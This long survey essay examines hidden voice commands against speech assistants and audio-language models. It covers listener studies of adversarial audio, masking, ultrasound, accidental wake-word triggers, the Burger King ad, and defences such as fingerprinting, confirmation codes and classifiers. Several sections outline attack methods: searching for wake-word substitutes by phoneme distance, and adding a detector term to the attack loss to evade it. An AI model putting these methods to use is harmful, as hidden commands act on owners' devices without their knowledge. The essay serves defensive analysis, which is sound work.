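A command can also sound like a voice but mean nothing to listeners. *Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant*, a 2018 paper, describes nonsense sounds that the assistant accepted as commands. The researchers played twelve of them to listeners online and got 17 usable sets of answers. Three people correctly wrote "turn on light" for one clip. Nobody recognised any of the other commands, or the wake phrase "Hey Google". Eight people heard no meaning in any of the sounds. Others wrote phrases such as "hands off the yacht", and one person thought a couple of the clips were French.

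*Nonsense Attacks on Google Assistant* also relied on transcription, so Lepori and Firestone's objection applies to it too. A strange voice is also more likely than a hiss to make a viewer curious. The same problem affects the commands in foreign languages and dialects that Liu and colleagues tried on audio-language models in 2026.

### What people heard in the songs

Yuan and colleagues, who hid commands in songs, asked 204 people on Mechanical Turk whether they heard anything abnormal. They could answer "no", "not sure", "noisy" or "words different than lyrics". In the songs meant to be given to Kaldi as files, the share of listeners who noticed something abnormal ranged from 15% for soft music to 28% for rock. It averaged 65% in the songs meant to be played through the air, which carry much stronger perturbations. No listener identified any word of a command.

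Most listeners who heard noise in the louder versions thought it had an innocent cause. On average, 40% of listeners thought it came from the loudspeaker or sounded like a radio, and only 2.2% thought it was part of the song. Fewer than 1% reported hearing words other than the lyrics. Yakura and Sakuma later misread the 2.2% as the share of people who noticed changed lyrics. The 40% figure is encouraging for an attacker because viewers are used to videos with poor sound.

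The survey seems to have included no unaltered songs, so it can't show how many people would have called an ordinary recording noisy. Many people also can't have heard every clip to the end. Each person was supposed to hear 26 clips of about 20 seconds, which takes almost nine minutes, but the survey reportedly lasted five or six.

Yakura and Sakuma questioned their listeners more closely. They used the six clips that had worked in all ten plays, and 25 people heard each clip three times. After the first hearing, the researchers asked whether anything was abnormal. They then told the listeners that the clip contained a voice and asked for the words. After the third hearing, they showed a list of eight phrases and asked which one was in the clip.

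Depending on the clip, between 32% and 56% of listeners reported something abnormal. They compared it to birds in the background, a bad phone connection or heavily compressed music. Nobody heard the phrase, even after learning that there was a voice. When they saw the list of eight phrases, 104 of the 150 listeners said they weren't sure. Of the 46 who chose a phrase, six (13%) were right, compared with the 12.5% expected from blind guessing.

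This last question is similar to the forced choices of Lepori and Firestone, and listeners did no better than chance on it. It is a slightly less sensitive test, because people with a correct hunch could still answer "not sure". Still, this result is better evidence that a command is unintelligible than any transcription test, and it suggests that music hides words more thoroughly than noise does.

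The strength of the perturbation poorly predicted what people noticed. Twelve of 25 listeners heard something abnormal in the Bach clip with "OK Google", where the perturbation was about as strong as the music, and 14 did in the Bach clip with "open the door", where it was weaker.

Listeners may notice more in songs designed to work on many recognisers. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* reports a test in which people listened through loudspeakers and described each clip as normal, noisy or containing background speech. They called 13% of the altered songs normal and 72% noisy, and heard speech in the remaining 15%. After a second hearing, they had recognised 3.7% of the commands. The 15% is much higher than the equivalent share in the survey by Yuan and colleagues. The wording of the options may explain part of the gap. A command may also need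 to contain more real speech sounds for recognisers with different designs to accept it.

Listeners responded similarly when the original recording was speech. *SirenAttack* (2019) reports a test in which 200 native English speakers heard clips altered in ways that made software mislabel them. The listeners correctly identified 92% of the altered clips, compared with 93.5% of the unaltered ones, and nobody heard the false label. About half the listeners found the altered clips at least a little noisy.

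### Can people hear a masked perturbation?

Masking is supposed to make that noise impossible to hear. Qin and colleagues tested this with 80 people, who listened through headphones and could replay the clips. The researchers asked three questions, each harder on the attacker than the last, about their own clips and about clips made with Carlini and Wagner's method, which doesn't use masking:

| Question | No perturbation | Carlini and Wagner's method | With masking |
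|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain any noise? (answered yes) | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two clips is the original? (answered correctly) | 50%, by guessing | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? (answered yes) | 85% | 24% | 76% |

Among people who heard a single clip, the difference between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that the perturbation goes unnoticed, because viewers also have no original to compare with. But people who heard both versions picked the original 66% of the time, so the perturbation was not strictly inaudible.

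These clips were meant to be fed to the recogniser as files. The group also made masked clips that could survive the echo of a simulated room. In those, 83% of listeners heard noise, compared with 6% for clean recordings and everyone for clips without masking. The masked clips worked only about half the time in the simulated rooms, so the attacker lost most of the concealment and still had an unreliable command.

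Listeners heard noise in 19% of the clean recordings in the first study and in 6% in the second. Qin and colleagues think that the second group had a clearer idea of what noise sounded like because they had heard some obviously noisy clips. In all such tests, the number of people who notice a perturbation therefore depends partly on what else they have just heard.

A later test, reported in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), was less favourable to masking. In it, 25 people, most of them in their twenties and in quiet surroundings, judged whether clips were clean. They accepted 82% of the originals as clean, but only 36% of the masked clips and 6% of those that combined masking with robustness to playback. The listeners could almost never hear any of the hidden words. Young people in quiet rooms notice flaws more easily, which may explain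 some of the difference from the earlier results. The two research groups also built their clips differently.

Masking also depends on a recogniser that responds to sound people can't hear. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a version of Kaldi designed to force attackers to use audible sound. Listeners scored several versions of speech, music and birdsong recordings against the originals. These versions included attacks on ordinary Kaldi and on the redesigned one, and the scores confirmed that the redesign made the perturbations easier to hear.

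### Claims that no listener has checked

Chen and colleagues used computed scores instead of listeners to assess the sound of clips made with AudioHijack, their attack on audio-language models. PESQ estimates how people would rate the quality of a speech recording, with a maximum of about 4.5. The AudioHijack clips scored 3.16, compared with 2.23 for clips from the better of two older methods. STOI estimates how much of the speech remains intelligible, on a scale from 0 to 1. The AudioHijack clips scored 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the older method.

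A high STOI score means people should still understand the original speaker, but it is a poor measure of whether they would notice a change. Both scores, like the signal-to-noise ratios for these clips, leave out the echo.

The evidence for ultrasonic commands is also mostly indirect, but stronger because it rests on the known limits of hearing. Lepori and Firestone accept that people can't understand a command carried on ultrasound, however sensitive the test. The evidence is less certain for near-ultrasound, because some young people may hear it.

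Almost no researchers have tested people who were busy with something else, as a viewer would be. The closest is the small experiment by Liu and colleagues, whose volunteers were using a Doubao phone. In the other studies, researchers told people to listen carefully to short clips. People listening that carefully probably notice more than a viewer would, so a finding that none of them understood the words is more convincing.

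### Unintelligible, unnoticed or inaudible

The table sorts the main methods by the three claims, based on what listeners did in tests or, where no listeners were tested, on the physics of hearing.

| Method | Unintelligible? | Unnoticed? | Inaudible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted speech (black-box, 2016) | Depends on the phrase | No | No |
| Computed noise (white-box, 2016) | Yes, unless the listener expects a message | No, though people may not take it for speech | No |
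| Songs altered for playback through the air | Yes, with rare exceptions | Often not, but people tend to blame poor sound | No |
| Masked perturbations in files | Yes | Yes in one test, mostly not in another | Not quite |
| Masked perturbations built to survive a room | Yes | No | No |
| AudioHijack's echo | Has no spoken command to understand | Plausible but untested | No |
| Near-ultrasound | Yes | Probably, for most adults | For many adults, but perhaps not for children |
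| Ultrasound | Yes | Yes, if the equipment makes no audible sound | Yes |

An ordinary soundtrack can't hold ultrasound, so someone who posts a video can't use the only strictly inaudible method in the table. Near-ultrasound comes closest to being inaudible, at least for adult viewers. The songs that worked when played through the air hid the words well, but many listeners noticed that something was wrong with the sound.

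## What the assistant does with the command, and what stops it

A correctly transcribed hidden command does harm only if the assistant also accepts the wake phrase, the voice passes any speaker check, and the phone permits the action even while locked. The lit screen and spoken reply must also go unnoticed until it is too late to intervene. How much noticing them helps depends on the command. The harms Carlini and colleagues considered in 2016 included switching on airplane mode, posting the owner's location on Twitter and opening a web page that attacks the phone. The owner can turn airplane mode off with a tap, but the other two actions may be over before anyone picks up the phone.

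### The checks between hearing and acting

Makers of assistants now check the wake phrase more than once. After the iPhone checks the phrase and the owner's voice, Apple checks the whole request to catch false alarms. This last check is presumably meant to reject speech from a television, among other things, so a hidden command may fail even if its wake phrase gets past the first detectors.

An Amazon Echo checks for the wake word twice, first on the device and then, with a more powerful recogniser, on Amazon's servers. If the servers don't find it, the Echo stops sending sound, according to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*. Amazon offers the same second check to other companies that build Alexa into their products.

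Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, looked inside a first-generation Echo to see how the first check works. The Echo's software scored each sound from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to the wake word, and normally responded above 0.57. While the Echo was playing music or in a call, the threshold dropped to 0.43, which made it easier to trigger. This was probably because the Echo's own sound made the owner harder to hear.

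Voice matching protects phones better than smart speakers. Smart speakers are meant to work for visitors, so a voice profile doesn't affect whether they wake. Makers use the profiles to personalise results, and Schönherr and colleagues note that a recording or a similar voice can fool the voice matching. Google, for example, treated people without a profile as guests and withheld personal results from them. Amazon currently describes its voice ID as a way to call people by name and tailor answers, and doesn't mention refusing strangers. A spoken command in a video can therefore make a smart speaker switch on the lights, no matter whose voice it is.

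Google has since replaced Google Now, the app in the 2016 phone tests, with Google Assistant. Assistant checked for the owner's voice on phones when Xia and colleagues tested it for NUIT.

An iPhone's owner can also stop Siri from responding while the phone is locked. Apple's *Change Siri settings on iPhone* described this setting for iOS 15, and O2's *How to select Siri settings on your Apple iPhone 16* shows it still in iOS 26. In *Siri fails to control Schlage Encode Plus when iPhone locked* (2026), a user complains on Apple's support forum that even when Siri is allowed to respond on a locked iPhone, it won't operate a front-door lock until the owner unlocks the phone. This is one person's report, not a statement of Apple's policy, but anyone worried about hidden commands would want the phone to behave that way.

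Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 describes several other controls. Owners can turn off the wake phrase or keep the phone from responding by laying it face down. Other settings add convenience but reduce protection. Owners can let Siri send messages without asking for confirmation, or make it answer silently, which removes the spoken reply that might have revealed a hidden command.

Amazon leaves voice purchasing on by default, but a customer can turn it off or make Alexa ask for a spoken code before each order. Anyone who joins Alexa+, the newest version of the assistant, gets Follow Up Mode, which lets people continue a conversation without repeating the wake word. Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may sometimes mistake a remark to somebody else in the room for a follow-up request. Alexa could presumably make the same mistake with a video, whose soundtrack would then need no wake word.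 However, the command would play while Alexa was listening for a follow-up only by luck.

The owner may still notice the command. An Echo gives a visible or audible signal whenever it starts sending sound to Amazon, and customers can play back the recordings later. Schönherr and colleagues compared the lights on 11 smart speakers with their network traffic and found that the lights were reliable on all but one. That speaker, made by Xiaomi, seemed to upload sounds that nearly triggered it while its light was off. But a light doesn't help if nobody is there to see it, and by the time the owner plays back a recording, the assistant has already responded to the command.

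### Broadcasts that set off devices

In April 2017, Burger King deliberately used the weakness in a television advertisement. *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes the advertisement, in which an actor playing an employee regrets that 15 seconds is too short to list the ingredients of a Whopper. The actor then says, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" Nearby Google Home speakers responded by reading out the start of the Whopper's Wikipedia article.

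The Burger King advertisement stopped working about three hours after its release. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, Google Home speakers still lit up when the advertisement played but said nothing, although they answered when a person asked about the burger. Google had evidently blocked the recording and not the question. Android Authority's *Burger King's new TV ad deliberately activates Google Home and Assistant* (2017) suggested that Google had registered the sound clip, as it does for its own advertisements.

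Burger King altered the audio and ran new versions that same night during two late-night talk shows. The change was very slight, according to Business Insider's *Burger King is defying Google's attempt to stifle its latest ad*. Burger King's spokeswoman said the new versions triggered the speakers every time. Meanwhile, Wikipedia users had been rewriting the article's first line, at one point adding cyanide to the ingredients, so strangers were choosing what the speakers might say in other people's homes. Roberts (2017), in *Burger King's Scheme to Turn On Google Home*, judged the stunt outrageous but not illegal. The US Federal Trade Commission declined to comment.

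Three months earlier, a television presenter had repeated a child's request to Alexa for a dollhouse and accidentally started orders on viewers' Echo speakers. Everyone in the room could hear both that command and the one in Burger King's marketing, so the two cases show only that these devices pick up sound from an ordinary television and act on it.

Schönherr and colleagues measured how often ordinary programmes wake a speaker when nobody has said the wake word. They placed the 11 speakers, from eight manufacturers, about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber and taped a light sensor over each activity light. They played 24 hours of audio from each of 13 English-language sources: five television series, four news programmes and four collections of recorded speech.

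They played each day of audio twice, because the same recording doesn't always produce the same response. Whenever a speaker lit up, they replayed the ten seconds around that moment ten more times to confirm the trigger. Two reviewers then checked the clip independently and threw it out if it contained the wake word or a relative of it, such as "Alexander" or "computerized". The speakers set to English produced these confirmed accidental triggers:

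| Wake phrase | Triggers in 13 days of audio | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" or "Hey Cortana" | 198 | 15.2 |
| "Alexa" | 100 | 7.7 |
| "Computer" | 80 | 6.2 |
| "Amazon" | 67 | 5.2 |
| "Echo" | 43 | 3.3 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | 23 | 1.8 |
| "Hey Siri" | 9 | 0.7 |

Few people leave a television playing all day a metre from a smart speaker in a silent room, so a home would have fewer false alarms than the test did. However, Consumer Reports describes a separate test in which a team counted 63 false alarms during 21 hours of audiobooks.

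Many of these triggers would have been useless to an attacker because Amazon's or Microsoft's servers rejected them. When that happened, an Echo's light went off after a second or two and the device didn't respond to any question that followed. Amazon's servers let through about half of the triggers, depending on the wake word. Microsoft's did much better and let through only eight of Cortana's. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues posted examples from *Game of Thrones*. "A letter" passed as "Alexa" on both the speaker and the servers, while "We like some privacy" passed only on the speaker.

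An attacker could use an accidental trigger, such as a character mentioning a letter, as a wake word that needs no hiding, because viewers would hear it clearly and find nothing odd in it. Schönherr and colleagues suggest combining such triggers with a perturbation that carries the command itself. They didn't try it, but about three quarters of the triggers for the Amazon and Google speakers worked in at least four of the ten replays, which is reliable enough for a video with a large audience.

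They also showed that anyone can search for such phrases systematically. Their program compares the phonemes of a candidate with those of the wake word:

distance = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

S is the number of phonemes that differ, D the number missing, I the number of extra ones, and N the total number of phonemes. The weights s, d and i set how much each kind of difference counts. "A lesson", which woke Alexa in the tests, lacks the "k" sound of "Alexa" and has an extra "n" at the end, so D and I are both 1. In the version that fitted the results best, an extra phoneme counted less than a fifth as much as a missing one. Extra sounds are apparently much less likely than missing ones to keep a speaker from waking, which helps explain why long, innocent phrases can wake it. A refined version of the program also took account of which phonemes were involved.

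The group had ten synthetic voices speak 50,000 English words and ranked the words by their distance from the wake word. Of the 100 words closest to "computer", 32 woke the speaker. The method found almost nothing for Google's two-word phrases, so the group recommended two-word wake phrases. Some iPhones now respond to "Siri" alone, but Apple has also changed its detectors since 2020, so the figures from that year don't show whether the shorter phrase causes more accidental activations.

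Noise rarely triggers a speaker unless someone has designed it to. Six hours of recorded noise without speech or music triggered none of the speakers. Across all the programmes, only two triggers came from something other than speech: a ringing phone in *New Girl* and a car horn in *The Simpsons*. The number of triggers is less certain than the table suggests, because the 2020 paper offers other researchers more than 1,000 verified examples from all its experiments, while *Exploring accidental triggers of smart speakers* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, offers more than 350.

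### How Amazon keeps its own advertisements from waking an Echo

Amazon's advertisements often feature people saying "Alexa", so the company uses acoustic fingerprinting to keep them from activating the Echo. A fingerprint is a compact summary of a particular recording. Software compares incoming sound with the fingerprint, and if they match, the Echo ignores the wake word.

Amazon can fingerprint its own advertisements in advance and store the fingerprints on its speakers, as Popular Science's *An 'acoustic fingerprint' should keep Alexa from waking* explains. Quartz traces the idea to a patent from September 2014, the year the Echo came out. Schönherr and colleagues found that their first-generation Echo could store only 50 fingerprints. Amazon sent it about 40 new ones each week, mostly for advertisements then on air. Amazon's servers also compared the sound with a larger collection.

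In *Audio Fingerprinting*, Amazon asks advertisers to submit the finished soundtrack at least 12 business days before a television campaign, or four before an online one. The three seconds before and after the word "Alexa" must contain distinctive sound at a similar volume. An advertisement can't open with "Alexa", because the method is unreliable without earlier sound to recognise. Amazon recommends leaving the word out of advertisements that will play on an Echo, because it can't reliably stop the speaker from waking itself.

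When a live broadcast uses the wake word without warning, Amazon has to make the fingerprint on the spot. Many Echo speakers wake at once and send in the same sound, so the servers can detect the surge and signal the speakers to stop. Fortune (2018) reported that this keeps 80% to 90% of devices from responding.

Fingerprints offer little protection against a hidden command in an online video. An attacker won't submit the soundtrack for fingerprinting in advance, and because viewers start a video at different times, Amazon may not see a surge. The Burger King case also shows how easily a small edit can defeat a block on a known recording. Fingerprinting could help once somebody has found the video, because a company could then block that soundtrack on every device without changing its recogniser. But the matching is imperfect, and Schönherr and colleagues saw their Echo report matches for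 commercials that weren't in its database.

An Echo owner who writes as Asphyhackr suspected a second method, in which the Echo ignores a voice that lacks certain high frequencies. Asphyhackr weakened those frequencies in a recording of someone saying "Alexa", and the Echo wouldn't wake even right next to the loudspeakers. According to Fortune, Amazon credited fingerprinting and didn't confirm the theory. Weakening part of a voice may simply make the wake word harder to recognise. If a device did check for missing frequencies, it might also reject hidden commands, but only those that lack the same frequencies.

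### The defences of 2016

When Carlini and colleagues published their attack, they knew of no device that defended against it, so they tested some defences themselves. The simplest was an alert: a beep, a vibration or a flashing light whenever the device accepts a command. Besides drowning out the beep with noise, an attacker might try to cancel it by playing the same tone half a cycle out of step. This works only if the timing is nearly perfect. With two equally loud tones of amplitude a, the amplitude that remains is

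2a · |sin(φ/2)|

where φ is the timing error as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle. A beep at 1,000 Hz has a wavelength of about 34 cm. If one of the sounds travels just 3 cm further than planned, φ is about 32° and 55% of the beep's amplitude remains, a reduction of only 5 dB. Whoever makes a video can't know where the viewer's head or phone will be, let alone the instant at which the beep starts. Carlini and colleagues found cancellation nearly impossible even in a model that made the attacker's job much easier than it would really be.

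Alerts fail because people stop noticing them. Studies have repeatedly found that users ignore security warnings, and if an assistant beeps after every ordinary request, its owner soon learns to ignore the beep. The group still thought alerts were worth having because they take almost no effort to add.

A stronger defence makes the user confirm the command aloud. A fixed confirmation such as "yes" adds little, since the attacker can hide that in the soundtrack too. The group therefore considered audio CAPTCHAs, recordings of distorted letters or digits that people are supposed to understand and computers aren't. They took 50 challenges from each of two services, cut them into pieces and sent the pieces to Google's recogniser. It transcribed more than two thirds of Google's own reCaptcha challenges perfectly, and more than half of those from NLP Captcha. In about 80% of the answers for each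 service, the number of wrong, missing or extra characters was at most 30% of the challenge's length. reCaptcha accepted some answers that were only nearly right.

Speech recognisers have improved a great deal since, so a puzzle that only people can solve is now a poor basis for a defence. This matters less for videos, because an ordinary soundtrack is a fixed recording and can't respond to a question. If a phone asked its owner to repeat two random digits, a recorded answer would be right one time in a hundred. Software that solves CAPTCHAs is a problem when the attacker has a microphone in the room and can respond in real time. The main obstacle is that few people would put up with a challenge every time they set a timer, which is why Carlini and colleagues proposed challenges only for damaging or irreversible commands.

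They also considered voice matching, but did not test it. It sometimes rejects the owner, which tempts people to turn it off, and it needs training for each member of a household. It can't work on a public kiosk whose users are strangers. It also doesn't stop an attacker who has recordings of the victim. Before 2016, researchers had already imitated George W. Bush's voice using ten minutes of his recorded speech.

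### Spoiling the sound and spotting it

The other two defences work on the sound itself and require no action from the user. The first is a filter that degrades every recording by deleting samples at random. A distorted command is already close to the limit of what the recogniser can understand, so a little more damage should make it unrecognisable, while normal speech is clear enough to tolerate the loss.

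The group tried this on the 27,589 distorted clips it had sent to Google's recogniser and on 16,440 normal recordings:

| Samples deleted | Distorted commands transcribed correctly | Loss of accuracy on normal speech |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.74% | – |
| 8% | 26.60% | 1.06% |
| 20% | 7.49% | 14.35% |

Deleting 20% of the samples stopped about four fifths of the distorted commands that had worked before, but it made recognition of normal speech less accurate than most owners would accept. Deleting 8% hardly affected recognition of normal speech but stopped only about a third of the commands. Carlini and colleagues concluded that a filter could be tuned to let normal speech through while "effectively eliminating" hidden commands, but no setting they reported did both.

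The second defence is a classifier, a program that sorts recordings into normal speech and hidden commands. The group used logistic regression, which multiplies each measured feature of the sound by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

P(hidden) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·v + b))

Here v is the list of features, and training sets the list of weights w and the constant b. The features were averages and standard deviations of short-term properties of the sound. The training recordings were normal speech and black-box commands, both with background noise added.

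The classifier caught 99.8% of the black-box commands and wrongly flagged 0.2% of normal speech. The group divided the recordings into ten parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other nine. This prevents it from scoring well by memorising recordings, but the test commands were made by the same procedure as the training commands.

A fairer test used sounds from other sources. The classifier wrongly flagged only 0.8% of 569 recordings of people with different accents, so it hadn't simply learned what one group of speakers sounds like. It caught 69.3% of 51 white-box sounds, a type it had not been trained on. That is respectable for such a simple program, but nearly a third got through even though nobody had designed them to evade it.

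Even a low false-alarm rate matters when attacks are rare. If one command in 100,000 were hidden, the classifier, at the measured rates, would almost certainly catch it but would also reject about 200 genuine requests. A company might accept those rejections, since an owner whose request fails will usually repeat it. But it couldn't sensibly show a warning each time, because practically every warning would be false and owners would learn to ignore those too.

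### When the attacker knows the defence

Every figure above comes from sounds made before the defence existed. An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the search. Carlini and colleagues expected this to be harder because the filter deletes different samples each time, so the attacker can't know which ones will go. But a search can average over randomness of a known kind. Later attackers did this with echoes, looking for one perturbation that worked across hundreds of simulated rooms, and the same method could be used with random deletions.

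A logistic classifier may be easier still to deceive if the attacker knows its weights. Its probability changes smoothly with the features, so the attacker can add it to the quantity that the search minimises:

ℓ(x, t) + γ · P(hidden | x)

As before, ℓ is the loss for the target text t. The second term is small when the classifier classifies the sound x as normal, and γ balances the two terms. Carlini and colleagues didn't run such an attack, but they warned that a command more like normal speech would probably defeat their detector. Two years later, songs and spoken sentences with hidden commands were more like normal speech than the hiss the group had used to train the classifier.

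Later defences look much less impressive under this test, where anyone has applied it. Das and colleagues did not test attacks built to survive MP3 compression, and the check proposed for NUIT was never tested against a signal designed to fool it. The best detector for AudioHijack, from 2026, was tested against such a signal, and its catch rate fell from 93% to 69%. A cloned voice might get past the speaker-separation defence that Liu and colleagues published in July 2026.

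Evading a defence can make a hidden command easier to hear. Carlini and Wagner had to make their perturbations about 10 dB louder to survive random noise, and a command in a video is already hard to conceal when its sound has to cross a room. The redesigned recogniser in *Dompteur* exploits this by forcing attackers to use sound that people can hear, without needing to detect the attack itself.

Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to keep some advantage for as long as people and machines process speech differently. That applies to defences that try to tell sounds apart, but not to a secret code for purchases or a lock on the front door, which don't depend on the sound. If Alexa asks for a four-digit code, an attacker who imitates the owner's voice perfectly still has a one in 10,000 chance of guessing it. With one guess on each of the 5,000 phones in Sherr's hypothetical kitten video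 attack, an average of half an order would go through.
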